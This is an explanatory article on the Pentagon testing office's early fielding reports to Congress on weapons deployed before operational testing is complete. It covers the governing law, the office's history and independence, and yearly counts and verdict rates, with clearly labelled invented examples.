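# Early Fielding Reports on US Weapons Deployed Before Operational Testing Is Finished

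## Operational testing and the office that oversees it

An early fielding report is an official US document about a weapon that the armed forces have decided to use before its main combat test is complete. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the testing office, or DOT&E in official documents) writes it for Congress and the Secretary of Defense. The office is part of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which uses the name Department of War in its recent documents. Since 2006, Congress has required the office to report what it has learned about such weapons, but troops may use them whatever the report contains. Whether a similar duty would suit the release of the most capable AI models is a newer question that depends partly on what Congress has learned from the weapons reports and what changed afterwards.

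### From development to full production

A major weapons program normally passes through a series of milestones, at which officials check set criteria before they let it into the next phase. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes the usual order. During development, engineers build prototypes and test them against the contract. Officials then allow low-rate production, a small first run that supplies test articles and early units. This run is often about a tenth of the planned purchase, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the Washington watchdog group POGO. Troops use some of those units in the initial operational test. After that, the Pentagon can approve full-rate production, in which the factory builds most of the order.

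Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapons program may not go beyond low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete, the testing office has reported on the test, and the defense committees in Congress have received the report.

A bad report does not block full-rate production. As POGO points out, the Secretary of Defense can proceed and Congress can provide the money even when the office describes serious deficiencies, as happened with the F-35 fighter. The rule requiring that report covers only the production decision, so a service can still take units from low-rate production to war. Congress wrote the early fielding duty for that situation.

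### One radio, three tests

The Pentagon distinguishes between developmental, live-fire and operational tests. To see what each can find, suppose the Army wants a new radio for its armored vehicles.

The developmental test establishes whether the radio meets its specifications. The manufacturer may run it, often on prototypes. Engineers set up six radios on a flat range and measure how far the signal carries and how quickly a set rejoins the network after losing it (two seconds). They also heat, freeze and shake the sets. They change the design and measure again until every result meets the specifications.

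Live-fire testing checks whether a system and its crew can withstand a hit or, for a munition, whether it destroys its target. Congress required it in 1986, after a long fight over the Bradley armored vehicle. POGO recounts that James Burton, an Air Force colonel, had struggled for years to get the Army to fire real antitank weapons at a Bradley with fuel and ammunition aboard. A radio would rarely need a live-fire test of its own, but this one rides in an armored vehicle. Testers fire at the loaded vehicle to check whether the radio's backup battery catches fire and whether the crew can still call for help, and the radio passes.

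In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use production-representative equipment under realistic combat conditions. In a test of a new radio, for example, a battalion takes forty vehicles into hilly country for four days against an opposing force with jammers. On the second day, the column crosses a ridge, and thirty radios lose the network within a minute and all try to rejoin at once. Their requests crowd the channel, each failed request triggers another, and nobody can communicate for eleven minutes. When this happens a third time, the crews go back to their old unencrypted radios, and the opposing force listens in.

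All of those radios met their specifications. The fault appears only when many sets lose the signal at the same time, and it becomes dangerous because of how tired crews sensibly respond. Engineers testing six sets on flat ground would never have found it.

Two rules in the U.S. Code protect this kind of finding. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the initial operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. An assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not count as the test. A simulation of the radio network would have caught the fault only if someone had already suspected it and modeled thirty sets rejoining at once.

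### Why Congress created the office

Before 1983 each military service planned, ran and judged its own operational tests under its own rules, and the testers often answered to the organization that was developing the weapon. In 1971 Congress ordered the Pentagon to start reporting operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to give the work to commands independent of the developers. According to the National Research Council, the problem outlasted these reforms because program managers earn promotion by getting their program to the next milestone, which gives their staff a reason to keep bad results from legislators. The council says Congress recognized this incentive, and that it was a primary reason for creating the office.

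At hearings in June 1983, Senator William Roth said that contractors wanted to reach production as fast as possible and that Pentagon officials did too, because their reputations were at stake. In his statement, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), he saw real benefits in speed "as long as we have an independent check". The same day GAO, Congress's audit office, warned in testimony published as *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983) that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform. One cause was that test ranges did not have enough aerial targets or equipment to simulate enemy electronic warfare.

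The older grievance was the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat. POGO quotes a marine who wrote that counts after a fight showed that as many as half the rifles had failed. The marine also knew of at least two others who had died within ten feet of the enemy with jammed rifles.

The scandal at the time was the Sergeant York, an air-defense gun meant to protect Army units from aircraft. GAO later testified that a check test begun in November 1981 showed that faults from the original competition remained. A planned seven-month reliability test never took place because the prototype was unfit for it. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* reported that the contractor and the Army's project manager then ran some reliability tests together. The Army's independent testers were to wait for production units. In 1985 GAO found too little operational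 testing before production on the B-1B bomber and two missiles as well.

The Sergeant York gun's early troubles were among the failures that led to the office's creation, but the tests that led to the gun's cancellation came afterwards. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered $54 million of trials under battlefield conditions, the new office monitored them, and its director, Jack Krings, called the gun "not operationally effective", Time magazine reported. The Pentagon had by then paid $1.8 billion for 65 guns. Weinberger cancelled the program in 1985.

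### What makes the office independent

The President appoints the director, a civilian, without regard to political affiliation, and the Senate confirms the appointment. Section 139 of the same title (the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*), the office's charter, makes the director and staff independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. The director can report views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The office cannot be responsible for developmental testing, beyond giving advice, so it does not evaluate its own work. It has access to any Pentagon record it considers necessary and can send observers to any operational test.

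The office's director must also approve the test plan and its funding in writing before a major program can begin operational testing. When the office reports on the finished test, Congress receives the same text as the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary may attach comments but cannot edit the report.

The office's independence has limits. The services run the tests, and the program being tested pays for them. The National Research Council observed that troubled programs tend to spend their money on development and leave little for testing. The President can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. Congress has both weakened and strengthened the office's charter, as the U.S. Code's notes to *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* show. In 1993 it removed a clause under which the director reported personally to the Secretary, and a year later it gave the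 director the right to communicate directly with the Secretary. In December 2025 it told the director to ensure that operational testing supports the acquisition system's objectives, and it required the Secretary to request enough money for the office.

The office's existence has not always been secure. In 1995, a senator who had helped write the law that created it gave a floor speech opposing a move to repeal that law (Congressional Record, 1995). In 2025, the office lost more than half its staff.

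### What the office judges

The office mainly judges whether a weapon is effective, suitable and survivable. A system is effective if a unit equipped with it can carry out its mission. The invented radio is not effective because the battalion could not coordinate, even though each set works as designed. A system is suitable if troops can keep it working in the field, which depends on reliability, repair, safety and training. The radio might be suitable if few sets broke and crews learned to use them quickly. A system is survivable if it withstands attack, including hacking. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason that systems fell short on survivability that fiscal year. The office also judges the lethality of weapons that are meant to destroy something.

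Adequacy is a judgment about the test. If the battalion had tested six radios on flat ground with no jamming, it would have seen no failures, but the office would still have had no grounds for calling the radio effective. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E rated the testing as adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partially adequate in 6 and not adequate in 4. The causes it listed for the shortfalls include too little data, tested equipment that differed from what the troops would get, and a lack of operational testing before early fielding.

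A missing verdict differs from a bad one. "Not effective" means that troops tried the system and could not do the job with it, whereas after an inadequate test the office may be unable to tell whether they could.

### Why weapons go into use early

War is the clearest reason to field equipment before testing is finished. In DOT&E's *FY 2010 Annual Report*, written while US troops were fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, the director listed rapid fielding first among the office's initiatives. The model was the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, a family of armored trucks that the Pentagon bought in a hurry. Testing showed that some versions needed improvements, and the changes followed quickly. The case for speed was strong because soldiers who waited for a fully tested vehicle would have kept riding in the old one. But the director also cautioned that new equipment must be an improvement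 and must not bring added risk into the field, which is hard to know without a test.

The Navy deploys ships before testing is finished for a different reason. A shipyard builds a class one vessel at a time over many years, so the first ship is used for testing but is also a working warship, and the Navy is reluctant to keep it in port until testing is over. An early fielding report in fiscal 2010 covered the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters.

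Each new software release can raise the question of operational testing again, because it can change what an aircraft does in combat even if the aircraft passed its initial operational test years ago. DOT&E's list of early fielding reports for fiscal 2025 includes several systems that are not new weapons in the ordinary sense, among them a software set for the Navy's F/A-18 and EA-18G jets, an update to the Aegis combat system on its warships and a new version of the Triton surveillance drone.

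The last reason is that the Pentagon now buys some weapons through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding that skips many steps of traditional programs. The Army used its rapid-fielding branch for the Next Generation Squad Weapons, which include the new XM7 rifle, and the office issued an early fielding report on them in June 2025. Congress anticipated some of this, and the 2006 act that created the reporting duty also ordered the Pentagon to review how its testing principles should apply to rapid acquisition and other new approaches.

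### Four kinds of report

The early fielding report is easy to confuse with three other documents from the same office.

| Report | When the office writes it | What it rests on | What waits for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fielding report | After a decision to use the system, before the full-rate decision | Whatever testing exists by then | Nothing |
| Report before full-rate production | After the initial operational test | That completed test | The full-rate decision |
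| Operational assessment | During development | Early trials, plans and other partial evidence | No production gate |
| Annual report | Every year, with a January 31 deadline | The year's testing across programs | Nothing |

Official lists usually file the report required before full-rate production under "beyond low-rate initial production" or "initial operational test and evaluation". An early fielding report also goes to the services and to the commanders whose forces will use the equipment, so that they know the equipment's limits.

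An operational assessment can come before there is anything to field. DOT&E assessed the Joint High Speed Vessel, a fast transport ship, before its main development phase and found that the Army's and Navy's plans for it did not match the ship they were buying. Both services revised their plans. The annual report is the broadest of the four reports. The office must produce an unclassified version, ask the services for comments, and print those comments in an appendix.

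The office can issue several reports on one system. In November 2024, it issued an early fielding report on the Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, a pod that Navy aircraft carry to jam enemy radar. Its report on the jammer's initial operational test followed in July 2025.

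## What the law requires when a system is used before testing ends

A single sentence in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, section 4171(b)(5), requires a report on early fielding. It applies if the Pentagon decides to put a major program into operational use, or to make procurement funds available for it, before the final decision on full-rate production. The director of the testing office must report to the Secretary of Defense and the defense committees in Congress "as soon as practicable" after the decision to use or fund the program. Congress left some practical questions open, such as what the director should write when testing has barely begun.

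### The sentence, clause by clause

The duty arises from a decision either to proceed to operational use (the use trigger) or to make procurement funds available (the funding trigger). The decision can come from anywhere "within the Department of Defense", so a service's decision to deploy a weapon can count, as can an order from the Secretary. Congress did not define operational use. A squadron that takes a new missile to the Pacific is plainly using it operationally, but it is less clear whether the duty applies when a crew borrows two test missiles for one patrol.

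Paragraph (5) does not require anyone to tell the director about the decision. The director has a right to see Pentagon records, but someone in the director's office still has to notice that a service is about to field a system.

The director, who is independent of the program, writes the report. It goes to the Secretary and to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in each house. Those committees authorize and fund the weapon, so they can act on bad news in ways the director cannot. The director's office also sends the report to commanders, but paragraph (5) does not require that.

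Paragraph (5) refers to paragraph (2) for the report's content. Paragraph (2) describes the report that follows an operational test, in which the director gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The director may add information about what the items can do. Paragraph (2) does not mention survivability.

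Congress set no fixed number of days for submitting early fielding reports, although it did set fixed deadlines elsewhere in the act that created the duty. It gave the Pentagon 30 days to pass on approved test plans for missile defense and nine months to report on a review of testing policy. The time for submitting an early fielding report starts only when the Pentagon has decided to field a weapon, so troops may have the weapon before the committees receive the report.

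### Why the factory waits and the troops do not

Paragraph (4) makes full-rate production wait for the director's report. A late report therefore delays it, so a program manager who wants to start it has good reason to finish the test and hand over the data.

Paragraph (5) reverses the usual order by requiring the director to report after the Pentagon has decided to proceed. Because the decision has already been made, a report that takes six months does not delay the program.

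Even a highly critical report from the director does not block full-rate production or early deployment. Before full-rate production, the congressional committees have the director's findings and can cut funding or attach conditions to it. But when a weapon is deployed early, they may have nothing from the director about it beforehand except a few paragraphs in the last annual report.

The early report does not require anyone to act. The service does not have to fix the faults, limit how troops use the weapon or explain why it fielded it before testing ended.

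### The 2006 amendment

Paragraph (5) comes from section 231 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2007 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 109–364*, 2006). The House adopted the final text on September 29, 2006, and the Senate adopted it the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2007 National Defense Authorization Act*. The President signed it on October 17. Documents from before 2022 cite the duty as section 2399, the old number of section 4171.

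Section 231 covered what its title called "emerging acquisition approaches". One was spiral development, an iterative process in which developers, testers and users work out together what a weapon must do. The Congressional Research Service's *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs* notes that this interaction can change how the technology develops. The existing testing rules were based on a simpler process. According to the National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), operational testing supported a decision to pass or fail a system before the Pentagon bought it in quantity. If a weapon reaches the troops in successive versions, they may be fighting with an early one long before anyone makes that decision.

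The U.S. House Armed Services Committee (2006) explained its own version of section 231 in May of that year. It objected that the testing office rated a system as not effective or not suitable whenever it fell short of its full written requirements. Such a rating is of limited use to a commander deciding whether to take the system to war. For instance, a helicopter that cannot lift its required load in high mountains might do well on a flat coast. The office had been adding assessments of this kind informally, and the committee wanted a formal statement on whether a system was acceptable under limited conditions. It also wanted testing rules that would give faster programs an independent assessment without hindering them.

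The bill the House passed, *HR 5122*, therefore rewrote the verdict in paragraph (2) to tie it to the users' own standards. The final act kept the old verdict but addressed the same concern more loosely, by letting the director add whatever information on operational capabilities seemed appropriate.

The House committee did not mention an early report in its explanation. Its reasons explain the wider content of the director's reports and apply only indirectly to paragraph (5) of the final act. The committee wanted an independent assessment of fast programs, which fits the new duty well but is weak evidence of what Congress meant by particular words.

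Another part of section 231 required the director to advise on tests of force protection equipment, including body armor, and to help speed up those tests. It stated that this gave the director no authority to approve the test plans or "to in any manner delay deployment". Congress repealed that part in 2008, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Paragraph (5) has no such disclaimer, but it has little need for one because it only empowers the director to report.

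Charles McQueary, who had become director in July 2006, discussed the new duty in DOT&E's *FY 2006 Annual Report* (2006). He had seen what he called heroic efforts to test and deliver equipment against roadside bombs, but he had also seen the services field systems that were not effective or not suitable. Even when systems went through the full process, the office often found them unsuitable, as it did in nine of its 26 reports before full-rate production in the previous three years. McQueary concluded that decision makers needed the office's assessments before early fielding as well as before full-rate production. Paragraph (5) requires less, because it allows the report to come after the decision.

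### The parallel duty for live-fire tests

Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets a separate production limit and reporting requirement for live-fire testing. A vehicle or other major system designed to protect its users may not go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired realistic munitions at it and the congressional defense committees have a report on the results. A missile or major munition faces a similar limit, but testers fire it at suitable targets.

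This requirement is easier to set aside than the one for operational tests. The Secretary can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain how the Pentagon will judge the system instead. In wartime or during a mobilization, the President can suspend any part of the section. Section 4171 has no comparable waiver for the initial operational test.

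Congress added the early reporting duty for unfinished live-fire tests in 2008, two years after paragraph (5), and used much of the same language. As in paragraph (5), a decision to use a system or to make procurement funds available for it creates the duty, and the report is due "as soon as practicable". But the Secretary of Defense, who heads the department that chose to field the system, submits this report to the committees.

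The live-fire duty also covers a shorter period. It applies only to decisions made before Milestone C, when officials approve entry into production and deployment. Low-rate production normally follows that approval. If a service sends a weapon to war during low-rate production, the director must submit a report under section 4171, but the decision comes too late to trigger the early live-fire duty.

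The 2008 text handles unfinished tests better because it requires a description of the status of testing, separate from the usual report on results. Officials can write a status report at any stage, even before anyone has fired a test shot.

### What the director owes while testing continues

Paragraph (5) calls for the report "under paragraph (2)", not a status report. Under paragraph (2), the director must prepare that report when operational testing ends. Taken literally, this wording would let the director wait for the end of a test that may be years away. Paragraph (5) would then add almost nothing, because the committees would receive the report anyway.

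The more sensible reading is that the director gives the opinions listed in paragraph (2) based on whatever testing exists. McQueary took this view, writing that developmental tests can yield useful information if they include some operational realism, though with less confidence, and that troops should understand the limits of any evaluation made before early fielding. The office issued its first early fielding report in April 2007, six months after the act became law. It covered the Army's Land Warrior system, according to DOT&E's *Congressional Reports Overview*.

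"As soon as practicable" still lets a director delay the report somewhat. If a service deploys a weapon in June and has a realistic trial planned for September, the director might reasonably wait three months to send the committees a much better report. But a director who waited two years for the initial operational test could give the same reason, and the law sets no limit on how long a delay it can justify.

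The wording also makes it unclear which report full-rate production must wait for. Paragraph (4) requires "the report with respect to that program under paragraph (2)", and paragraph (5) uses the same words for the early report, so someone could argue that an early report satisfies both paragraphs. Even then, a major weapon could not enter full-rate production until its initial operational test was complete, because section 4171(a) separately forbids it. But subsection (a) covers fewer programs than paragraph (4), and a program outside it need only wait for the report. The office has avoided the problem in cases such as the Next Generation Jammer by writing a second report after the initial operational test.

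### How far the funding trigger reaches

Read literally, the funding trigger is very broad. The Pentagon normally pays for low-rate production with procurement funds, and low-rate production by definition comes before the full-rate decision. Nearly every major program would therefore require an early report to Congress as soon as production began, whether or not any unit planned to use the weapon.

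The office does not seem to have read the law that way. It oversaw 293 programs in 2006 and issued three early fielding reports in fiscal 2007. The comparison is rough because many of the 293 would not have been in low-rate production, but three is still very few. The office's summary for 2007 repeats both triggers, but its name for the document refers only to fielding.

A narrower reading would limit the funding trigger to unusual purchases, such as a large wartime order that a service places before testing is over. This would explain why the clause exists, because without it the Pentagon could buy most of a fleet without ever taking a formal full-rate decision. But Congress wrote no such limit into paragraph (5), and *10 U.S.C. § 4205* shows that it could have. That section requires the Pentagon's yearly budget documents to include operational test data on weapons for which it requests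 procurement money, with an exception for money requested only for certain purchases. The live-fire duty avoids this problem because it ends at Milestone C, so its funding trigger applies only to money that arrives unusually early.

### Which programs count

Paragraph (6) takes its definition of a major program from the office's charter, *10 USC 139*. A program counts if it meets the Pentagon's general definition, now in section 4201, or if the director designates it as major. Designation is important for early fielding because a small or unconventional program may fall outside the general definition and still get equipment to soldiers quickly. By designating such a program, the director can bring it under both the gate in paragraph (4) and the disclosure duty in paragraph (5).

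The director's choices therefore partly determine what Congress hears about. In 2006 the office oversaw roughly a fifth of the Pentagon's approximately 1,400 acquisition programs with a government staff of about 45, and McQueary questioned whether it had the right criteria for choosing which programs to oversee. Its annual report that year had entries on the Defense Travel System and a health records system, so oversight reached well beyond weapons. The House committee, however, worried about outer tactical vests, which cost too little to meet the legal thresholds even though soldiers' lives depended on them. A director can also withdraw a designation, which ends the duty to report on the program's early use unless the program meets the general definition.

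For live-fire testing, the Secretary holds the equivalent power to add systems to the list.

### Who can read the report

Paragraph (5) does not require the office to publish an early fielding report or to write an unclassified version, as it must for the annual report. In fiscal 2007, the office printed the summary of the Land Warrior report in its annual report. It left out the summaries for the Stryker Mobile Gun System, an armored vehicle with a large gun, and for a Navy torpedo, citing classification for both. The committees had all three reports.

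Congress and its committees can also request information about operational testing without waiting for a formal report. The charter requires the director to comply, but a committee must first know that there is something to ask about.

### An invented missile, 2028 to 2030

Suppose the Navy is developing a missile for its aircraft to fire at ships. The program meets the general definition of a major program, so the director does not need to designate it as one. The dates and test results below are invented, but the duties are those in current law.

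| Date | What happens | What the law requires | What Congress knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | The Pentagon sends Congress budget documents that request money for the first 40 missiles | Operational test data in the budget documents, unless an exception applies | Engineers have fired three missiles at a barge, but there has been no operational test |
| June 2028 | Officials grant Milestone C approval and allow low-rate production | The period covered by the early live-fire duty closes | Nothing new about performance |
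| October 2028 | The Pentagon releases the procurement money | Taken literally, paragraph (5) requires an early report; the office's past practice suggests that none would follow | Nothing new about performance |
| January 2029 | The testing office issues its annual report, as it will again a year later | The yearly reporting duty | A short entry lists the barge shots and the planned tests |
| May 14, 2029 | During a crisis, the Navy decides to send 12 missiles to sea | The use trigger applies, and the director must report as soon as practicable | Only what the Navy or the press chooses to reveal |
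| July 9, 2029 | An aircraft carrier sails with the missiles | Nothing has to happen first | The committees still have no report from the director on the deployment |
| August 20, 2029 | The director sends the early fielding report | This meets the duty in paragraph (5) | Six of seven missiles hit the barge, but nobody has tested them against jamming or decoys |
| April to July 2030 | Navy crews carry out the initial operational test | The director must approve the test plan and its funding beforehand | Nothing new until the reports arrive, unless a committee asks |
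| October 2030 | The director reports on the test, and the Secretary reports on lethality | Both reports must reach the committees before full-rate production | Four of ten missiles chased decoys, and the director rates the missile as not effective |
| November 2030 | The Pentagon approves full-rate production anyway | The gates are open, because the tests are complete and the committees have the reports | The committees know about the decoys before the decision and can withhold money |

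The carrier's crews have the missile for fifteen months before Congress learns that decoys fool it. Six weeks after the carrier sails, the committees learn from the early report that the Navy is relying on a missile without knowing how well it works against decoys. The report can't reveal the fault itself, because nobody has looked for it yet, but the committees could then ask for an earlier test or press the Navy to keep an older missile on board as well.

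If the Navy had instead decided in April 2028 to deploy a few early missiles, before Milestone C, the director would still have had to report under paragraph (5). The Secretary would also have had to tell the committees how far live-fire testing had progressed. Both would have had little to report, because the missile had been fired at a barge only three times.

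## How many reports there have been and what they could conclude

Counts for eleven of the nineteen fiscal years from 2007 to 2025 total 42 early fielding reports. The testing office usually wrote between one and five a year until 2014, and it wrote seven in each of fiscal 2023 and 2025. In many of its evaluations, the office does not reach a full verdict. In more than a third of all the evaluations it published in fiscal 2025, including early fielding reports, it had too little data to judge at least one of effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

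### Reports by fiscal year

The federal fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2008 ran from October 2007 to September 2008. A year marked "not checked" may have had any number of reports.

| Fiscal year | Early fielding reports | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 | Land Warrior soldier equipment, Stryker Mobile Gun System, Mk 48 torpedo |
| 2008 | 3 | Excalibur guided artillery shell, Virginia-class submarine, San Antonio-class amphibious ship |
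| 2009 | 4 | Two versions of an air command center for the Middle East, MC-12W surveillance aircraft, an Army drone |
| 2010 | 1 | Littoral Combat Ship |
| 2011 | 4 | Mk 48 torpedo software, a Navy satellite terminal, MQ-8B drone helicopter, Precision Lethality bomb |
| 2012 | 2 | Names not checked |
| 2013 | 3 | Names not checked |
| 2014 | 5 | Massive Ordnance Penetrator bomb, Manpack radio, Littoral Combat Ship, a submarine-hunting sonar, a torpedo defense for ships |
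| 2015–2019 | Not checked | |
| 2020 | 3 | Names not checked |
| 2021–2022 | Not checked | |
| 2023 | 7 | Zumwalt destroyer, Ford aircraft carrier, Abrams tank with a new protection system, an anti-ship missile, Triton drone, two software sets for Navy jets |
| 2024 | Not checked | |
| 2025 | 7 | Next Generation Jammer, Next Generation Squad Weapons, Triton drone, and software for the F-22, Navy jets, Aegis warships and air operations centers |

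The totals for 2012 and 2013 come from DOT&E's *Activity Summary* and *FY13 Activity Summary*, and DOT&E gave a similar total for 2020. DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016) put the number of reports sent to Congress since 2009 at more than 20. The table lists 19 for fiscal 2009 to 2014, which leaves at least two for fiscal 2015 and 2016 together. If DOT&E began counting in October 2009, the four reports from fiscal 2009 are excluded and the minimum is six.

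A single year's count can mislead. Three of DOT&E's four reports for fiscal 2009 are dated September, the last month of the fiscal year. If DOT&E had finished them a month later, the table would show one report in 2009 and four in 2010.

The rise to seven reports in fiscal 2025 is larger than chance would usually produce. DOT&E averaged about three a year from fiscal 2007 to 2014, and if reports arrived independently at that rate, only about one year in 25 would have seven or more. But DOT&E also changed how it lists them. In fiscal 2014, it listed the reports it sent to Congress separately from those it did not. The ones it did not send included a sixth early fielding report, on JLENS, a radar carried by tethered balloons. The fiscal 2025 list combines reports to the services, Congress and the Secretary, so some of the seven may not have gone to Congress.

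Early fielding reports have also been a large share of the office's work before. Leaving aside the yearly report on missile defense, they made up 3 of 11 reports to Congress in fiscal 2007 and 2 of 27 in fiscal 2012. In fiscal 2025 they were 7 of 28 system evaluations, about the same share as in 2007. But they have become more common relative to the number of programs the office oversees. DOT&E (2007) was monitoring 288 programs, or 96 for each early fielding report. By September 2025, after merging some entries and removing others, it had 173 systems on its oversight list, or about 25 for each report.

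### From war equipment to software updates

The office's lists give little more than names and dates, so sorting the systems takes some judgment. The table below covers the 34 reports whose subjects appear above. It lists the MC-12W and the Army drone of 2009 under war equipment, although both are aircraft.

| Kind of system | Fiscal 2007–2011 | Fiscal 2014 | Fiscal 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
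| Equipment for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ships and submarines | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Other aircraft and drones | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Software updates | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Other weapons and equipment | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 14 |

The subjects of the reports have shifted toward software. In the early years, the typical subject was something the Army or Air Force wanted in a war zone quickly, such as the Excalibur shell, which DOT&E covered in October 2007. The only software update on the early lists is for the Mk 48 torpedo, covered in March 2011. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E reported on two software sets for the Navy's F/A-18 family within two months, and in fiscal 2025 four of the seven reports were on software. Moving a few doubtful cases to different rows would not reverse this shift.

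War equipment disappears from the count of early fielding reports partly because DOT&E filed some of its reports on urgently needed equipment under other names. In fiscal 2010, it put its reports on the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles under "special reports", and a year later it did the same with a Stryker armored vehicle that had a new hull to protect soldiers from roadside bombs. DOT&E had described that Stryker as a rapid acquisition for troops in Afghanistan. In fiscal 2014, the office tested an "urgent materiel release" version of an artillery guidance kit and filed the result as an operational assessment, which it did not send to Congress.

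The move to software also means that more reports do not necessarily cover more weapons. A ship class may need one or two early reports, but a jet gets new software repeatedly, and each release can lead to another report. The F/A-18 family accounts for three of the 14 reports in fiscal 2023 and 2025, and the Triton drone for two. Altogether, the 34 reports cover about 28 systems.

### When the office cannot reach a verdict

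In fiscal 2025, DOT&E published 28 evaluations of individual systems, including the seven early fielding reports. In ten of the 28, DOT&E did not have enough data from early fielding and early testing to judge at least one of effectiveness, suitability and survivability, so it commented on the system's progress toward them instead. In eight evaluations, DOT&E had never planned to judge at least one of the three, because an earlier report had covered it or it was out of scope.

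The office judged effectiveness in 11 of the 28 evaluations and gave no verdict on it in the other 17. If planned omissions and a lack of data explain all 17, planned omissions account for at most eight, so at least nine of the ten evaluations that lacked data had no verdict on effectiveness, the question of most interest to a commander.

The office does not identify the ten in its summary. But 12 of the 28 evaluations come from early fielding or early testing: the seven early fielding reports, four operational assessments and one operational demonstration. If all ten are among these 12, at least five of the seven early fielding reports lacked one or more verdicts.

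The invented missile from the earlier example hit a barge with six of seven shots, or 86 percent. Suppose the Navy needs it to hit 80 percent of the time. With so few shots, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 percent to more than 99 percent, so the results are consistent with a missile that easily meets the requirement or one that misses more than half the time. Firing more shots at the barge would narrow the range but would not show how the missile performs against jamming or decoys. A report that explains how little the results prove is still useful, because a commander who reads it can plan to fire several missiles at each ship.

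Early tests can justify a bad verdict sooner than a good one. If the missile had missed the undefended barge with five of six shots, the office could be confident that it falls short, because a missile with a true hit rate of 80 percent would do that badly in only about one of every 600 six-shot tests. Its aim would be unlikely to improve under jamming. But hitting an easy target doesn't show that the missile can hit hard ones. The absence of a bad verdict in an early report is therefore some reassurance if testers have tried hard to make the system fail, but almost none if they have barely tested it.

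The office's ratings of the tests themselves look better than this might suggest. In fiscal 2025 it rated 16 of 26 fully adequate, which it called comparable to the previous nine years. The other ten are not necessarily the same ten that lacked data for a verdict. A small early trial can meet every requirement of its plan and still be too small to show whether a unit can fight with the system. Even after larger tests, the office reported problems that more trials of the same kind would not have solved, such as safety restrictions, networks that testers were not allowed to attack and unvalidated computer models.

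### Results for the systems the office could judge

The office also publishes the share of systems that received a good verdict, drawing on all of its system evaluations and not just early fielding reports. These rates leave out every system on which it reached no verdict, so the effectiveness rate probably excludes most early fielding reports.

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | 95 percent confidence interval | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
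|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 11% to 69% | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 5% to 54% | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 21% to 79% | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The interval for 4 of 11 is wide because 11 is a small number. To calculate it, suppose that every system has the same chance, p, of being rated "effective." The probability that exactly k of 11 systems get that rating is C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems from 11. The lower end of the interval is the value of p that gives a 2.5 percent chance of four or more "effective" ratings. Setting the sum of the terms for k = 4 to 11 equal to 0.025 and solving for p gives 10.9 percent. The upper end, 69.2 percent, is the value of p that gives a 2.5 percent chance of four or fewer.

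The earlier rate of 53 percent is well inside that range. If nothing had changed, the office would find four or fewer effective systems out of 11 in about one year in five. The fall in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, since a result that low would occur in about one year in 17 at the old rate. But survivability rose, and one unusual result among three measures is not very surprising. A single year of these figures is poor evidence that US weapons are getting better or worse.

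The low effectiveness rate also depends on how one counts mixed results. The office rated four of the 11 systems as partially effective and three as not effective. Some of these seven could not complete a main mission, while others broke down too often or did poorly in particular conditions. The suitability results were plainly bad. The office rated eight of 13 systems as not suitable and two as partially suitable, because of problems with reliability, safety and training.

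### Deployments and systems missing from the counts

The office lists the reports it wrote, but it does not publish a list of the decisions that should have led to one. Seven reports in a year could cover every early deployment or only a fraction of them, since the law does not require anyone to tell the office about early deployments. In a year with one report, such as fiscal 2010, there may have been few early deployments, or the office may have missed some or reported on them under another heading. That year it also sent the Secretary a report on the air defense system around Washington that does not appear on its list of reports to Congress.

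DOT&E's *Congressional Reports* shows that, besides the two classified summaries it withheld in fiscal 2007, the office withheld one of three the next year. The public at least knows those reports exist. But several of the office's yearly activity summaries carry a notice that security rules prevent it from identifying classified programs, so an early fielding report on a secret aircraft, for example, might not be counted.

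Public access to the annual reports has varied too. The office removed formerly public information from one of them and reversed course a year later, after members of Congress objected, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023). POGO later found that the office had taken the menu of annual reports, which went back to 2000, off its publications page, and argued that the law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. A July 2026 version of DOT&E's *Publications* includes the menu.

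The performance rates are also hard to generalize from because the office does not choose programs at random. Besides the most expensive programs, it has picked those that strongly interested Congress or senior Pentagon officials, those that several services had to test together, and existing systems undergoing major changes. Risk is not one of its criteria, but troubled programs tend to attract interest, so the office may review a disproportionate number of difficult ones. Weapons fielded early are not a random sample of these programs either. A service might field a weapon early because it has done well in development, or because troops need it so badly that they will accept it even if it has not.

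## What the reports said about particular systems

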